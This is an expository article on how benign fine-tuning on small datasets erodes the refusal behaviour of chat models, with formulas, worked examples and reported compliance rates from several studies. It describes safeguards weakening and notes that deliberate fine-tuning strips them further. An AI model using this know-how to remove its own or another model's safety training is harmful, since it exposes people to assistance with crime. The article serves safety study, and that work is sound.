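# How much safety behaviour survives when a model is fine-tuned on a small dataset

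## What fine-tuning on a small dataset does, and how retention is measured

Fine-tuning means further training an existing AI model on a smaller dataset that suits one user's purpose. A developer trains a language model once and releases it, and other people fine-tune their own copies to answer customers, mark homework or write in a house style. The original, or shared model, has normally had safety training, so it refuses requests for help with crime or violence. Its fine-tuned copies often refuse less, even when the new training data contain nothing harmful. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed this for the chat models Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Later work has tried to establish how much of the shared model's behaviour the copies keep, and why they lose refusal in particular. The loss is harder to explain when users mean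 no harm than when they fine-tune a model to strip out its safeguards, though Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports larger losses when the removal is deliberate.

There are many such users. Alibaba counts more than 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen family of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's *hf derivatives monthly*, a table of models on a large public repository, lists fewer, 134,553. Of these, 94,320 are adapters, small add-on files that work only together with the base model, and 28,908 are fine-tuned models. OpenAI is phasing out self-serve hosted fine-tuning, where the user uploads data and never handles the weights. It closed the service to new organisations on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from 6 January 2027.

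### From the shared model to one user's copy

Suppose a heating firm has 300 replies that its staff wrote to customers, and wants a chat model to answer in the same way. The model it downloads has already been trained in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer adjusted the model's weights, several billion numbers, until the model predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) well across an enormous body of text. After pretraining alone, a model will continue almost any text, including a burglary plan. In the second stage, the developer trained the model on example requests with good answers, and then on people's preferences between answers. The good answer to a harmful request is a refusal to help. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this second stage as changing what the model does with harmful content, which it already knows about from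 pretraining.

The firm now trains its copy on the 300 replies, its local dataset. The data are benign: they have no harmful content, and the firm has no wish to weaken safety. For each customer message u the dataset holds a target answer a, and training changes the weights θ so as to make that answer more probable. The quantity it minimises, the fine-tuning loss, is

L(θ) = −Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ),

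with the sum running over the examples. The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the product is 0.08 and the loss is 2.53 (in natural logarithms). If training raises them to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.43.

The fine-tuning loss is summed only over the training examples, which here are boiler enquiries, so it doesn't penalise the model for losing refusals. If the fine-tuned model still refuses to help a burglar, that is because training on boiler enquiries happened not to change that behaviour.

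Training lowers the loss in steps. The software takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient g (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − ηg,

where η is the learning rate. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch, and most users make several. The number of updates is therefore the number of examples, divided by the batch size, times the number of epochs, and a small dataset does not by itself make that number small. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 examples in batches of 20 for five epochs, which comes to 25 updates. The heating firm would make 75 with the same settings. The minimum in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide is ten examples, and the sample job there has a batch size of one and runs for ten epochs. Ten examples on those settings give 100 updates, four times as many as Guo and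 colleagues made with ten times the data. If the copy then follows its examples too loosely, the advice in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* is to add an epoch or two, which means still more updates on the same few examples.

How far the weights move also depends on the learning rate. Many recipes replace the plain step above with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient so that each weight moves by roughly η at most per update. With Adam at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the rate Guo and colleagues chose, 25 updates can shift any one weight by at most about 0.00125. If every weight in an eight-billion-weight model moved that far, the total distance in weight space (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) would be about 112. Real runs move the weights much less than this maximum because successive steps partly cancel. The maximum is proportional to the learning rate, so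 at 10⁻⁵ it is a fifth as large for the same 25 updates. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that, on the same data, smaller learning rates weakened the safety of Qwen3-8B less.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

The firm must also decide which weights may change. In full fine-tuning, all of them may, and the result is a complete second model. The common alternative is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheaper procedure. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices. Where the shared model has a matrix W₀, the copy has

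W = W₀ + BA,

with B tall and narrow and A short and wide. The narrow dimension, r, is the rank of the correction.

An ordinary matrix in a mid-sized model is 4,096 by 4,096, and full fine-tuning can change all 16,777,216 of its entries. At rank 16, B has 4,096 × 16 entries and A has 16 × 4,096, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many. B starts at zero, which makes the product BA zero too, so the copy behaves exactly like the shared model until the first update.

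Hu and colleagues designed LoRA to save storage and memory. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, they trained rank-4 corrections to two of the matrices in each attention layer. One user's correction took up 35 megabytes, against 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model. One shared copy plus corrections for a hundred users would therefore fit in about 354 gigabytes, where full fine-tuning would need 35 terabytes. This saving in storage probably explains much of the number of adapters in the Hugging Face table. LoRA restricts the shape of the change to each matrix but not its size, so the 131,072 numbers can grow as large as training makes them. Users also tend to train them at a higher learning rate than in full fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues, for example, used 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning.

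### Counting refusals

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for instructions on robbing a bank, and it declined in one sentence. They then trained a copy with LoRA on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday instructions and answers, and its reply to the same request opened with a numbered plan. A copy trained the same amount on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, still declined.

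One request proves little, so researchers put several hundred to each model and count. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model carries out:

harmful compliance rate = (requests carried out) ÷ (requests made).

Many papers call the share of harmful requests that a model complies with the attack success rate, even when nobody is attacking the model. Because reading every answer by hand would be slow, a second language model usually judges them. Qi and colleagues assembled 330 requests, 30 for each of eleven kinds of prohibited use, had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and counted only the answers that scored 5. Cao and colleagues used 288 requests and had two judge models from different families sort the answers into refusals, deflections (a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance and incoherent text. The two judges agreed on whether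 an answer complied for 98.7% of the answers from LoRA copies and 93.3% of those from fully fine-tuned copies. Rates from these two schemes are not directly comparable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also notes that most such experiments are single runs.

Retention is how much of a measured behaviour of the shared model remains in the copy. The simplest version is the copy's score divided by the shared model's. For the heating firm, with invented figures, the results might look like this:

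| Test | Shared model | Firm's copy | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft replies that staff would send unchanged | 55% | 85% | (improved) |
| General-knowledge questions answered correctly | 70% | 68% | 97% |
| Harmful requests not carried out | 96% | 60% | 63% |
| Harmful compliance rate | 4% | 40% | (a loss, so no ratio) |

A firm that ran only the first two tests would be satisfied with its copy. The same comparison also measures forgetting, which is a drop in performance, caused by later training, on something the shared model could do. This copy's score fell by two points on general knowledge and 36 points on refusal. The term "forgetting" does not specify what happened inside the model.

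Even the simple ratio depends on some choices. If the knowledge questions offer four options each, guessing alone scores 25%, so it may be fairer to compare the copy's 43 points above guessing with the original's 45, which gives 96%. "Not carried out" is also broader than "refused". A copy so damaged that it answers in gibberish would score perfectly on the third row, which is a good reason to label incoherent text separately, as Cao and colleagues do.

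They also tested models partway through training. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, harmful compliance rose by 22 points in total, 9 of them in the first 25 of 200 updates. Each update used eight examples, so the model had trained on only 200 examples by then, about as many as a small business might collect in an afternoon.

### How far apart two models are

The compliance rate counts whole answers, so it moves in jumps, while the probabilities behind those answers shift smoothly. KL divergence (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler) measures the smooth part. If the shared model gives each possible answer y the probability p(y), and the copy gives it q(y), the divergence is

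KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)].

The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the copy gives less probability to answers that the shared model favoured. For example, a harmful request might have only two possible answers, refusing and complying, with the shared model refusing with probability 0.95. If fine-tuning lowers that probability to 0.55, the divergence is 0.41, and if it lowers it to 0.45, the divergence is 0.59. A copy that always gives its most probable answer still refuses at 0.55 but complies at 0.45, so the compliance rate doesn't change until the refusal probability has already fallen most of the way.

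The average KL divergence depends on which prompts are included. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss of a behaviour as the fall in the average log-probability of its proper answers. It proves that this fall equals the KL divergence averaged over that behaviour's own prompts, on the idealised assumption that the shared model was exactly right on them to begin with. For refusal, those prompts are harmful requests. A copy can differ very little from the shared model on one kind of prompt and a lot on another, so the heating firm could not use its own test messages to measure how its copy responds to requests about burglary. Divergence on the new task may still be related to losses elsewhere. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that it reliably predicts how much a model forgets elsewhere. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relation, with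 a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and the drop on other tasks.

For small updates there is a formula that connects the divergence to the weights. Write Δθ for the copy's weights minus the shared model's. The divergence is zero when Δθ is zero and can never be negative, so it has a flat bottom at that point, and no term simply proportional to Δθ survives. The first term that does is quadratic:

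KL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) defines by this same expansion. To compute it, one draws answers from the model on the chosen prompts, takes the gradient s of each answer's log-probability with respect to the weights, and averages the products s sᵀ. F measures how strongly a small weight change in each direction alters the model's output probabilities. A direction has high curvature if a tiny step along it changes those probabilities a lot.

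Take two updates, both of length 0.1. One points in a direction where F has curvature 100, the other in a direction where it has curvature 1:

½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5

½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005

The two copies are equally far from the shared model in weight space, but by this measure one has changed its output a hundred times as much as the other. Real updates combine steep and flat directions. If an update of length 0.1 lies almost entirely in the flat direction, with a component of only 0.01 in the steep one, the divergence is about 0.01, and the steep component accounts for half of it. If F is computed from harmful requests, its steepest directions are the safety-sensitive ones, where small changes alter refusals most. For a given direction, the divergence is proportional to the square of the update's length. If cutting the learning rate to a fifth made the update a fifth as long in the same direction,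 the divergence would fall to a twenty-fifth.

The error in the formula grows with the cube of the update's length, and a divergence of 0.5 is already large, so the first result is at best a rough guide. The way researchers estimate F also calls for caution. Guo and colleagues, for example, use fixed refusals as the answers instead of drawing answers from the model. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) shows that this shortcut gives the same matrix when the fixed answers follow the model's own distribution, which they no longer do for a copy that has largely stopped refusing.

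There are four main views of how fine-tuning affects refusal in copies of a shared model. The first is that a copy kept close to the shared model changes little, as shrinkage in statistics pulls an estimate made from little data toward a reference value. The second is that safety behaviour is lost before other abilities because it depends on a few sensitive directions. The third is that the loss varies with the data and training settings, so no single figure describes it. The fourth is that the copy still recognises harmful requests as harmful but refuses them less often. The disagreements are about whether other abilities fade in the same way, whether a formula for very small updates holds for deep networks after real training, whether keeping the copy close to the shared model can preserve refusals without preventing it from learning the user's task, and whether a refusal test shows what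 the copy has retained.

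## View 1: a model held close to the shared one changes little

The first view is based on shrinkage. When observations are few, a statistician can usually get a more accurate estimate by moving it partway toward a sensible reference value than by using the observations alone. In fine-tuning, the estimate is the copy's weights, the observations are the local dataset, and the reference value is the shared model. On this view, a copy estimated well from only 300 examples should end up near the shared model, and a copy near the shared model should behave much like it, including in what it refuses. Statisticians have proved the claim about estimation for simple models, but the claim about behaviour needs further assumptions, which a regression with two weights is enough to show.

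### Estimating one number

A single number is easier to reason about than several billion weights. Suppose the heating firm wants its model to write replies of the right length, and has n staff replies to learn from. Their lengths vary around the firm's true mean μ with variance σ², the noise. Other firms' true means vary around a shared value m with variance τ², the spread between users. Assume for now that the firm knows m.

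The firm could use the average of its own replies, x̄, whose expected squared error is σ²/n. It could also ignore its replies and use m, whose expected squared error, averaged over firms, is τ². Or it could mix the two and give the shared value a weight s:

μ̂ = (1 − s)x̄ + sm.

The error of the mixture is (1 − s)(x̄ − μ) + s(m − μ). The two terms are independent and each averages zero, so their product drops out of the expected square:

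expected squared error = (1 − s)²σ²/n + s²τ².

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s/(1 − s) = σ²/(nτ²), and therefore

s = σ²/(σ² + nτ²).

With this weight the error comes to sτ². The table takes σ² = 4 and τ² = 1, with lengths in sentences.

| Replies (n) | Best weight on the shared value | Error, own average only | Error, shared value only | Error, best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
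| 1 | 80% | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 17% | 0.20 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.04 | 1 | 0.038 |

With four replies, the firm's own average and the shared value are equally inaccurate, and their midpoint has half the error of either. If the four replies average eight sentences and the shared value is six, the best estimate is seven. With 100 replies averaging eight sentences, the best estimate is 7.92, and the shared value hardly matters.

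Training with a penalty produces the same estimate. Let the firm choose μ̂ to minimise

½(μ̂ − x̄)² + (λ/2)(μ̂ − m)²,

where λ is the anchor strength, the price of moving away from the shared value. The minimum is at (x̄ + λm)/(1 + λ), which gives the shared value a weight of λ/(1 + λ). This equals the best weight when

λ* = σ²/(nτ²).

In the example, λ* is 1 at four replies and 0.04 at 100. Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) derived λ* in *Ditto* for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model together while each keeps its own data. They didn't need to assume that m is known, because their shared value is an average over all the users' data. The best λ is still σ²/(nτ²), but uncertainty about m adds a little error, so with ten firms and four replies each, the error is 0.55 instead of 0.50. If both the noise and the spread between users follow normal distributions, no other way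 of using the same data has a lower expected error.

### Who gains and who loses

The expected error above is an average over firms. For a single firm whose true mean lies d sentences from the shared value, the error is the sum of a variance of (1 − s)²σ²/n, which comes from chance in the sample, and a squared bias of s²d², which comes from the pull toward the shared value. At four replies and a weight of one half, a firm with d = 1 has a variance of 0.25 and a squared bias of 0.25, so it gains as much as the average firm. A firm with d = 3 has a squared bias of 2.25 and a total error of 2.5, whereas ignoring the shared value would have given an error of 1. The two errors are equal at d = √3, about 1.73 sentences, and under a normal distribution about one firm in twelve lies further out than that.

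These results don't depend much on the distributions being normal. Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Model Averaging*, made almost no assumptions about the two distributions. If the local average has expected squared error e₀ and the other estimate has e₁, the best weight on the other estimate is e₀/(e₀ + e₁). That weight is above zero whenever the local average has any variance, so some pull always helps. But a pull of more than twice the best weight increases the error, and this limit is easy to exceed when there is plenty of data. At 100 replies the best weight is 3.8%, and a firm that chose 10% would have an error of 0.042, compared with 0.040 with no pull. The firm also can't calculate the best weight from its own data, because e₁ depends on its unknown true mean.

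The reference value m may itself be off-centre. If it lay two sentences from the middle of the firms' true means, e₁ would rise from 1 to 5 and the best weight at four replies would fall from a half to a sixth, but the error would still drop from 1 to 0.83. *Finite-Sample Risk Approximation and Risk-Consistent Tuning for Generalized Ridge Estimation* (2025) extends this to nonlinear models, where a wrong target can still lower the error if the strength of the pull suits it, and a closer target lowers it more. The pull reduces variance wherever the target lies, but *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) points out that it reduces bias only if the target is nearer the truth than the unshrunk estimate. Nobody builds a chat model by averaging the needs of its future users, so although one is probably a good reference for a heating firm, no theorem guarantees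 that it is at the centre of what such firms need.

### From several means to a neural network

The idea is more than sixty years old. James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, considered p unknown means with one observation of each and a noise variance of 1. The natural estimate is the list of observations x, and its total expected squared error is p. They multiplied the whole list by a factor below one,

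(1 − (p − 2)/‖x‖²) x,

and proved that for three or more means the total expected error is lower whatever the true means are. (If the observations happen to lie very close to zero the factor turns negative, but the result holds anyway.) When ten means are all exactly zero, the error falls from 10 to 2. The gain fades as the true means move away from zero, though it never quite disappears. The data set the strength of the pull: with ten means the factor is 0.6 if ‖x‖² is 20 and 0.96 if it is 200. Zero has no special role here, since one can subtract any fixed reference first and add it back afterwards.

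This result is stronger than the calculation for the heating firm because it doesn't use τ² or assume anything about how the true means are spread. But it applies only to the total, so the estimate of one unusual mean can still be worse, as it was for the firm with d = 3.

*Ridge Regression* (Hoerl and Kennard, 1970) applied a similar pull to regression coefficients, which ordinary least squares estimates badly when the inputs are closely related. The method adds a penalty of k times the squared length of the coefficient vector. As k rises from zero, total variance falls immediately while squared bias barely grows at first, so some small k always lowers the error. The paper also pointed out that a Bayesian would get the same estimate by assuming beforehand that the coefficients are normally distributed around zero.

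For someone with a good earlier model, zero is an odd thing to assume. Van Wieringen and Binder (2020), in *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets*, put the earlier estimate β₀ in its place and minimised

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β − β₀‖²,

where the rows of X are the inputs and y holds the targets. The solution is

β̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹(Xᵀy + λβ₀).

Machine learning had adopted the same kind of penalty by then. Mean-regularised multi-task learning, which goes back to Evgeniou and Pontil (2004), trains models for several related tasks together and pulls each toward their average. Ditto pulls each user's model toward a separately trained shared model instead, and *One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning* (2025) uses the same squared-distance penalty.

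Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, fine-tuned deep networks with a penalty that pulls the weights toward their pretrained values. They called it L²-SP, where SP stands for starting point. The usual penalty in fine-tuning at the time was weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero. Their networks had learned to classify either scenes (Places 365) or objects (ImageNet), and they fine-tuned them on smaller image collections. They then put the original classification layer back and tested each network on its old task. Accuracy before fine-tuning was 54.7% on Places 365, the old task for the indoor-scenes row below, and 76.7% on ImageNet, the old task for the other rows.

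| New task | New-task accuracy, weight decay | New-task accuracy, L²-SP | Points lost on old task, weight decay | Points lost on old task, L²-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Objects, 30 images per category | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Objects, 60 images per category | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 | 3.6 |

For indoor scenes, retention of the old task rose from 56% to 90%, and the new task improved as well. The new task gained more when there was less data, two points with 30 images per category and about one point with 60, as the formula for λ* predicts. This is the best early evidence for the first view in deep networks. However, the comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because weight decay pulls the weights away from their starting values and may have caused some of the forgetting in the fourth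 column. The old task was also image classification, much like the new one. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine treat the link with Stein's result as an analogy, since it isn't clear what the "true parameters" of a deep network would be.

The test results in Ditto fit the same pattern. On a collection of handwritten characters, a single shared model classified 80.4% correctly, models trained only on each device's own data 62.8%, and Ditto's anchored models 83.4%. On images of clothing, the three figures were 91.1%, 87.6% and 94.3%. In a second comparison on the handwriting data, Li, Hu and colleagues included copies that started from the shared model and trained on local data with no penalty. Those copies reached 81.5%, against 83.6% for Ditto. So about 19 of the 21 points between purely local training and Ditto came from starting at the shared model, and the other two came from the penalty.

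Shrinkage has worked well outside the linear case as a way to serve local users from little data. Bekci, Jasin and Uichanco (2026), in *Borrowing Strength Across Stores*, estimated what customers would choose in each of several hundred clothing shops. Their choice model is nonlinear, so its error doesn't split exactly into variance and squared bias, but they proved that the suitable pull towards the shared estimate still weakens as a shop gathers more data or as shops differ more. They then ranked products by predicted revenue and measured the share of actual revenue that came from the top-ranked products. That share was 2.6 percentage points higher with the shrunken estimates than with purely local ones, and 3.1 points higher than with one estimate for all shops.

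### Directions that the data leave alone

Most people who fine-tune a chat model don't penalise distance from the shared weights. The first view can still apply, because training starts at those weights, and in a linear model the starting point affects the final weights however long training runs.

Take a model whose output for an input x is the product x·w, with weights w. For one example with target y, the gradient of the squared error is a multiple of x. Each update therefore moves the weights along the training inputs and never at right angles to all of them. If there are fewer examples than weights, and no input is a combination of the others, gradient descent started at w₀ eventually fits every example exactly and stops at

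w = w₀ + X⁺(y − Xw₀),

where X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X. The bracket is what the shared model gets wrong on the local data, and X⁺ converts that error into the shortest correction that removes it. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, describe the same end point in terms of directions: in directions that the new inputs span, the model takes on the new task's weights, and in all others it keeps the pretrained ones.

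A model with two weights illustrates what this means for safety. Let the shared model have weights w₀ = (1, 1), and let its safety behaviour be its output for the input (0, 1), which equals the second weight. The user has one example, with target 3.

If the example's input is (1, 0), the shared model's output is 1 and the error is 2. The correction changes only the first weight, so the copy ends at (3, 1) and safety is still 1.

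If the input is (1, 0.5), the shared model's output is 1.5 and the error is 1.5. The squared length of the input is 1.25, so the weights move by 1.5/1.25 = 1.2 times the input, to (2.2, 1.6). The new output is 2.2 + 0.8 = 3, as the user wanted, and safety has risen from 1 to 1.6. Although nothing in the example concerned safety, it changed because the input overlapped with the weight that safety depends on. If the target had been 0, the same overlap would have lowered safety to 0.4.

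The argument for the first view is that this overlap should be tiny in a large model. The heating firm's 300 replies span at most 300 directions, and a model with eight billion weights has eight billion. If the safety direction were random relative to the data, on average only about four parts in a hundred million of its squared length would lie in directions that training can reach. Counting every token as a separate example, at 100 tokens a reply, raises that to about four parts in a million. But the replies about robbing a bank that Cao and colleagues got from their two copies are hard to explain if the direction is random. On the linear account, everyday instructions must overlap with refusal far more than they would by chance, and more than math problems do.

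A penalty limits the damage to safety where there is overlap. With the input (1, 0.5) and a penalty of 1.25 on squared distance, van Wieringen and Binder's formula gives weights of (1.6, 1.3), so safety shifts by 0.3 instead of 0.6. But the output on the user's example is then 1.6 + 0.65 = 2.25, which is halfway from 1.5 to the target of 3. With one example, the penalty can only shrink the change in the weights, not alter its direction, so here it halves the change in both safety and the user's task.

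Stopping early works in nearly the same way. At a learning rate of 0.1, each update on this example removes an eighth of the remaining error. After five updates the output is 2.23 and safety is 1.29, close to the values the penalty produced. A user who makes few updates at a low learning rate therefore keeps the model close to the shared one, perhaps without knowing it.

With several examples the penalty becomes more selective. If the training inputs have total squared length d² along some direction (more precisely, along a principal axis of the data), the copy makes a fraction

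d²/(d² + λ)

of the change that the data call for in that direction. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine derive this weighting for L²-SP near a minimum of the loss, and *Ridge Regularization* (2020) gives the matching formula for the bias of ordinary ridge regression. For λ = 1.25, a direction with d² = 100 gets 99% of its change, and one with d² = 1 gets 44%. This is good news for the first view if the local data touch safety only faintly, for then the pull blocks much of the side effect at little cost to the task. If safety lies along one of the directions that the local data exercise most, the pull does almost nothing for it.

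Distance from the shared model is therefore a poor guide by itself, and Shachaf and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about performance on the new task. In a simulation with 1,000 weights, they kept the distance between the old and new tasks' ideal weights constant and varied only the direction of the difference. When the difference lay in the 50 directions where the new inputs varied most, the error fell to zero well before there were as many examples as weights. When it lay in the other directions, the fine-tuned copy did better with very few examples but improved more slowly.

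These formulas assume outputs that are linear in the weights, and how far they carry over to deep networks is in dispute, but a weaker guarantee needs no linearity. Suppose training minimises the loss L(w) plus (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖², and suppose the total ends no higher than it began. At the start the penalty was zero. Since L can't be negative,

‖w − w₀‖ ≤ √(2L(w₀)/λ).

With a starting loss of 2 and λ = 100, the copy lies within 0.2 of the shared model. If the steepest direction for refusals has a curvature of 100, the quadratic formula for KL divergence then allows a divergence of up to 2 on harmful requests, which is too loose a bound to protect refusals. At λ = 10,000, the distance and the divergence are each at most 0.02, so the copy's refusals can barely change. A strong enough pull therefore preserves behaviour, but experiments are needed to show what a language model can still learn under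 it.

### What the best pull leaves out

λ* minimises the error on the user's own task, and that error doesn't include any measure of safety. In Ditto's experiments, most devices chose λ by accuracy on their own validation data. Users would naturally do the same, but this accuracy doesn't measure changes in refusals.

The pull toward the shared model also has less effect as data accumulate. Suppose the user in the regression example collects n examples with the input (1, 0.5) and noisy targets that average 3, and keeps the penalty at 1.25 while summing the loss over the examples. The copy then makes a fraction n/(n + 1) of the full correction. Safety moves to 1.3 with one example, 1.55 with ten and 1.59 with a hundred, close to the 1.6 it reaches with no penalty. This is right for estimation, because a hundred examples deserve more trust than one, but it doesn't help someone who wants refusals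 to stay the same. Limiting the shift in safety to 0.1 with a hundred examples would take a penalty of 625, and the output on the user's task would then reach only 1.75.

But house style and refusal need pulls of very different strengths. Firms differ a good deal in how they write to customers, so τ² is large and the formula favours the local data. They differ very little in which crimes they want a chat model to refuse to help with, so τ² for refusal is close to zero, and at exactly zero the formula gives the shared value a weight of 100% however large n becomes. A single λ has to cover both, and a user who tunes it on boiler enquiries will get the value that suits house style.

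The two aims may be compatible, since some set of weights surely exists that would let the model write like the firm's staff and still refuse to help burglars. *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) analyses a case of this kind, where one set of weights is best for both the old data and the new. It divides the copy's error into a bias from imperfect starting weights and a variance from noisy labels. It shows that pretraining on enough old data can match training on new data alone (for a large class of problems, about N² old examples are as useful as N new ones), and that a little fine-tuning can greatly reduce the number of old examples needed. These results concern error on the new data, so they don't show that fine-tuning will find weights that also preserve everything else.

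In the regression example, gradient descent doesn't find the weights that fit the new data and preserve safety. The weights (2.5, 1) do both, giving exactly 3 for the input (1, 0.5) and leaving safety at 1, but they lie 1.5 from the shared model. Gradient descent reaches (2.2, 1.6), which is only 1.34 away. Spreading the correction over both weights makes it shorter but disturbs safety. Here, staying as close as possible to the shared model, measured as plain distance, leads to the worse of the two solutions.

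A different measure of distance would fix this. Hoerl and Kennard also considered a separate penalty for each direction and found that the best one is σ² divided by the square of the true coefficient there. When the pull is toward a shared model instead of zero, the change that the user needs takes the place of the coefficient, so a direction in which the user needs no change should have a very large penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 on the first of the two weights and 10 on the second, the output on the user's example is 2.86 and the safety value is 1.007. In the image experiments, Li, Grandvalet and Davoine tried a version that penalised each weight according to its Fisher information on the old task. It did no better than plain L²-SP on the new tasks, but it slightly reduced the losses on the old ones, from 5.3 points to 4.9 for indoor scenes and from 4.7 to 4.2 for dog breeds. To use such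 a penalty for refusals, a developer has to know which directions refusals depend on. The two-weight example defines these directions, but in a model with eight billion weights the developer has to measure them.

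## View 2: safety behaviour is lost before other abilities

On the second view, refusals depend on a few directions in weight space that ordinary training easily disturbs. A fine-tuned copy can then lose most of its refusals while still answering exam questions almost as well as the original model. Experiments can test fairly directly whether refusals are lost before other abilities. The cause is harder to establish, and the evidence for the proposed one is weaker than the evidence for the loss itself.

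### Refusals lost to ordinary data

The early figures come from Qi and colleagues (2023), who fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch at the officially recommended settings. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's hosted service, where they could choose only the number of epochs. Their benign datasets were Alpaca, Dolly (another public collection of instructions and answers) and LLaVA-Instruct (conversations about images). To use LLaVA-Instruct, they joined Llama-2 to an image encoder. They put their 330 harmful requests to each model before and after training.

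| Model | Training data | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ for the same model because each dataset came with its own system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), used both before and after training. In every benign run, the models complied with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more often than with other harmful requests, perhaps because the developers' safety data covered those topics less well. Mixing 250 safety examples into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but using 1,000 did not lower it further. Training on openly harmful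 examples reduced both models' refusals far more than benign training did.

We can't conclude much about small datasets from these results, because Alpaca has about 52,000 examples, which makes about 400 updates in one epoch with batches of 128. The table also shows only that safety fell, while the second view is that safety falls before other abilities do. Qi and colleagues left open two explanations, ordinary forgetting and a tension between being helpful and being harmless.

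Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), a group that includes three of the same authors, later measured both safety and task performance in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three narrow tasks. Its harmful compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on dialogue summaries, to 15.4% after database queries and to 3.3% after math word problems. Its task score rose on all three, from 14.9 to 99.1 in the case of database queries. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, a chat model from Google, learned the same tasks, but its harmful compliance rate started at 1.8% and never exceeded 2.9%. Evidently, not all chat models have refusals as fragile as Llama-2's.

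### Refusal and general knowledge in the same copies

Guo and colleagues compared how fine-tuning affects safety behaviour and other abilities. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 to 5,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, with two random seeds per setting. They tested each copy's refusals on Qi and colleagues' 330 requests, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and its general abilities on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC-Easy (school science) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage).

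Under full fine-tuning, 100 Alpaca examples raised Llama's harmful compliance rate from 6.2% to 75.4%, and Qwen's from 7.3% to 63.6%. With 100 Dolly examples, the rate reached 66.9% for Llama and 73.6% for Qwen. With LoRA, by contrast, Llama's rate was 2.4% after 100 Alpaca examples, slightly below its starting rate, and 44.8% after 5,000.

The table below gives each copy's retention. Knowledge scores are measured above the level expected from guessing (25% on MMLU, 50% on BoolQ), and refusal is the share of harmful requests the copy did not carry out. All the copies were fine-tuned on Alpaca.

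| Copy | Harmful compliance | Refusal kept | MMLU kept | ARC-Easy kept | BoolQ kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 26% | 69% | 79% | 75% |
| Llama, full, 5,000 | 71.2% | 31% | 7% | 53% | 67% |
| Llama, LoRA, 100 | 2.4% | (improved) | 99% | (improved) | (improved) |
| Llama, LoRA, 5,000 | 44.8% | 59% | 92% | 89% | (improved) |
| Qwen, full, 100 | 63.6% | 39% | 91% | 87% | 98% |
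| Qwen, full, 5,000 | 57.9% | 45% | 52% | 73% | 77% |
| Qwen, LoRA, 5,000 | 9.1% | 98% | 95% | 96% | (improved) |

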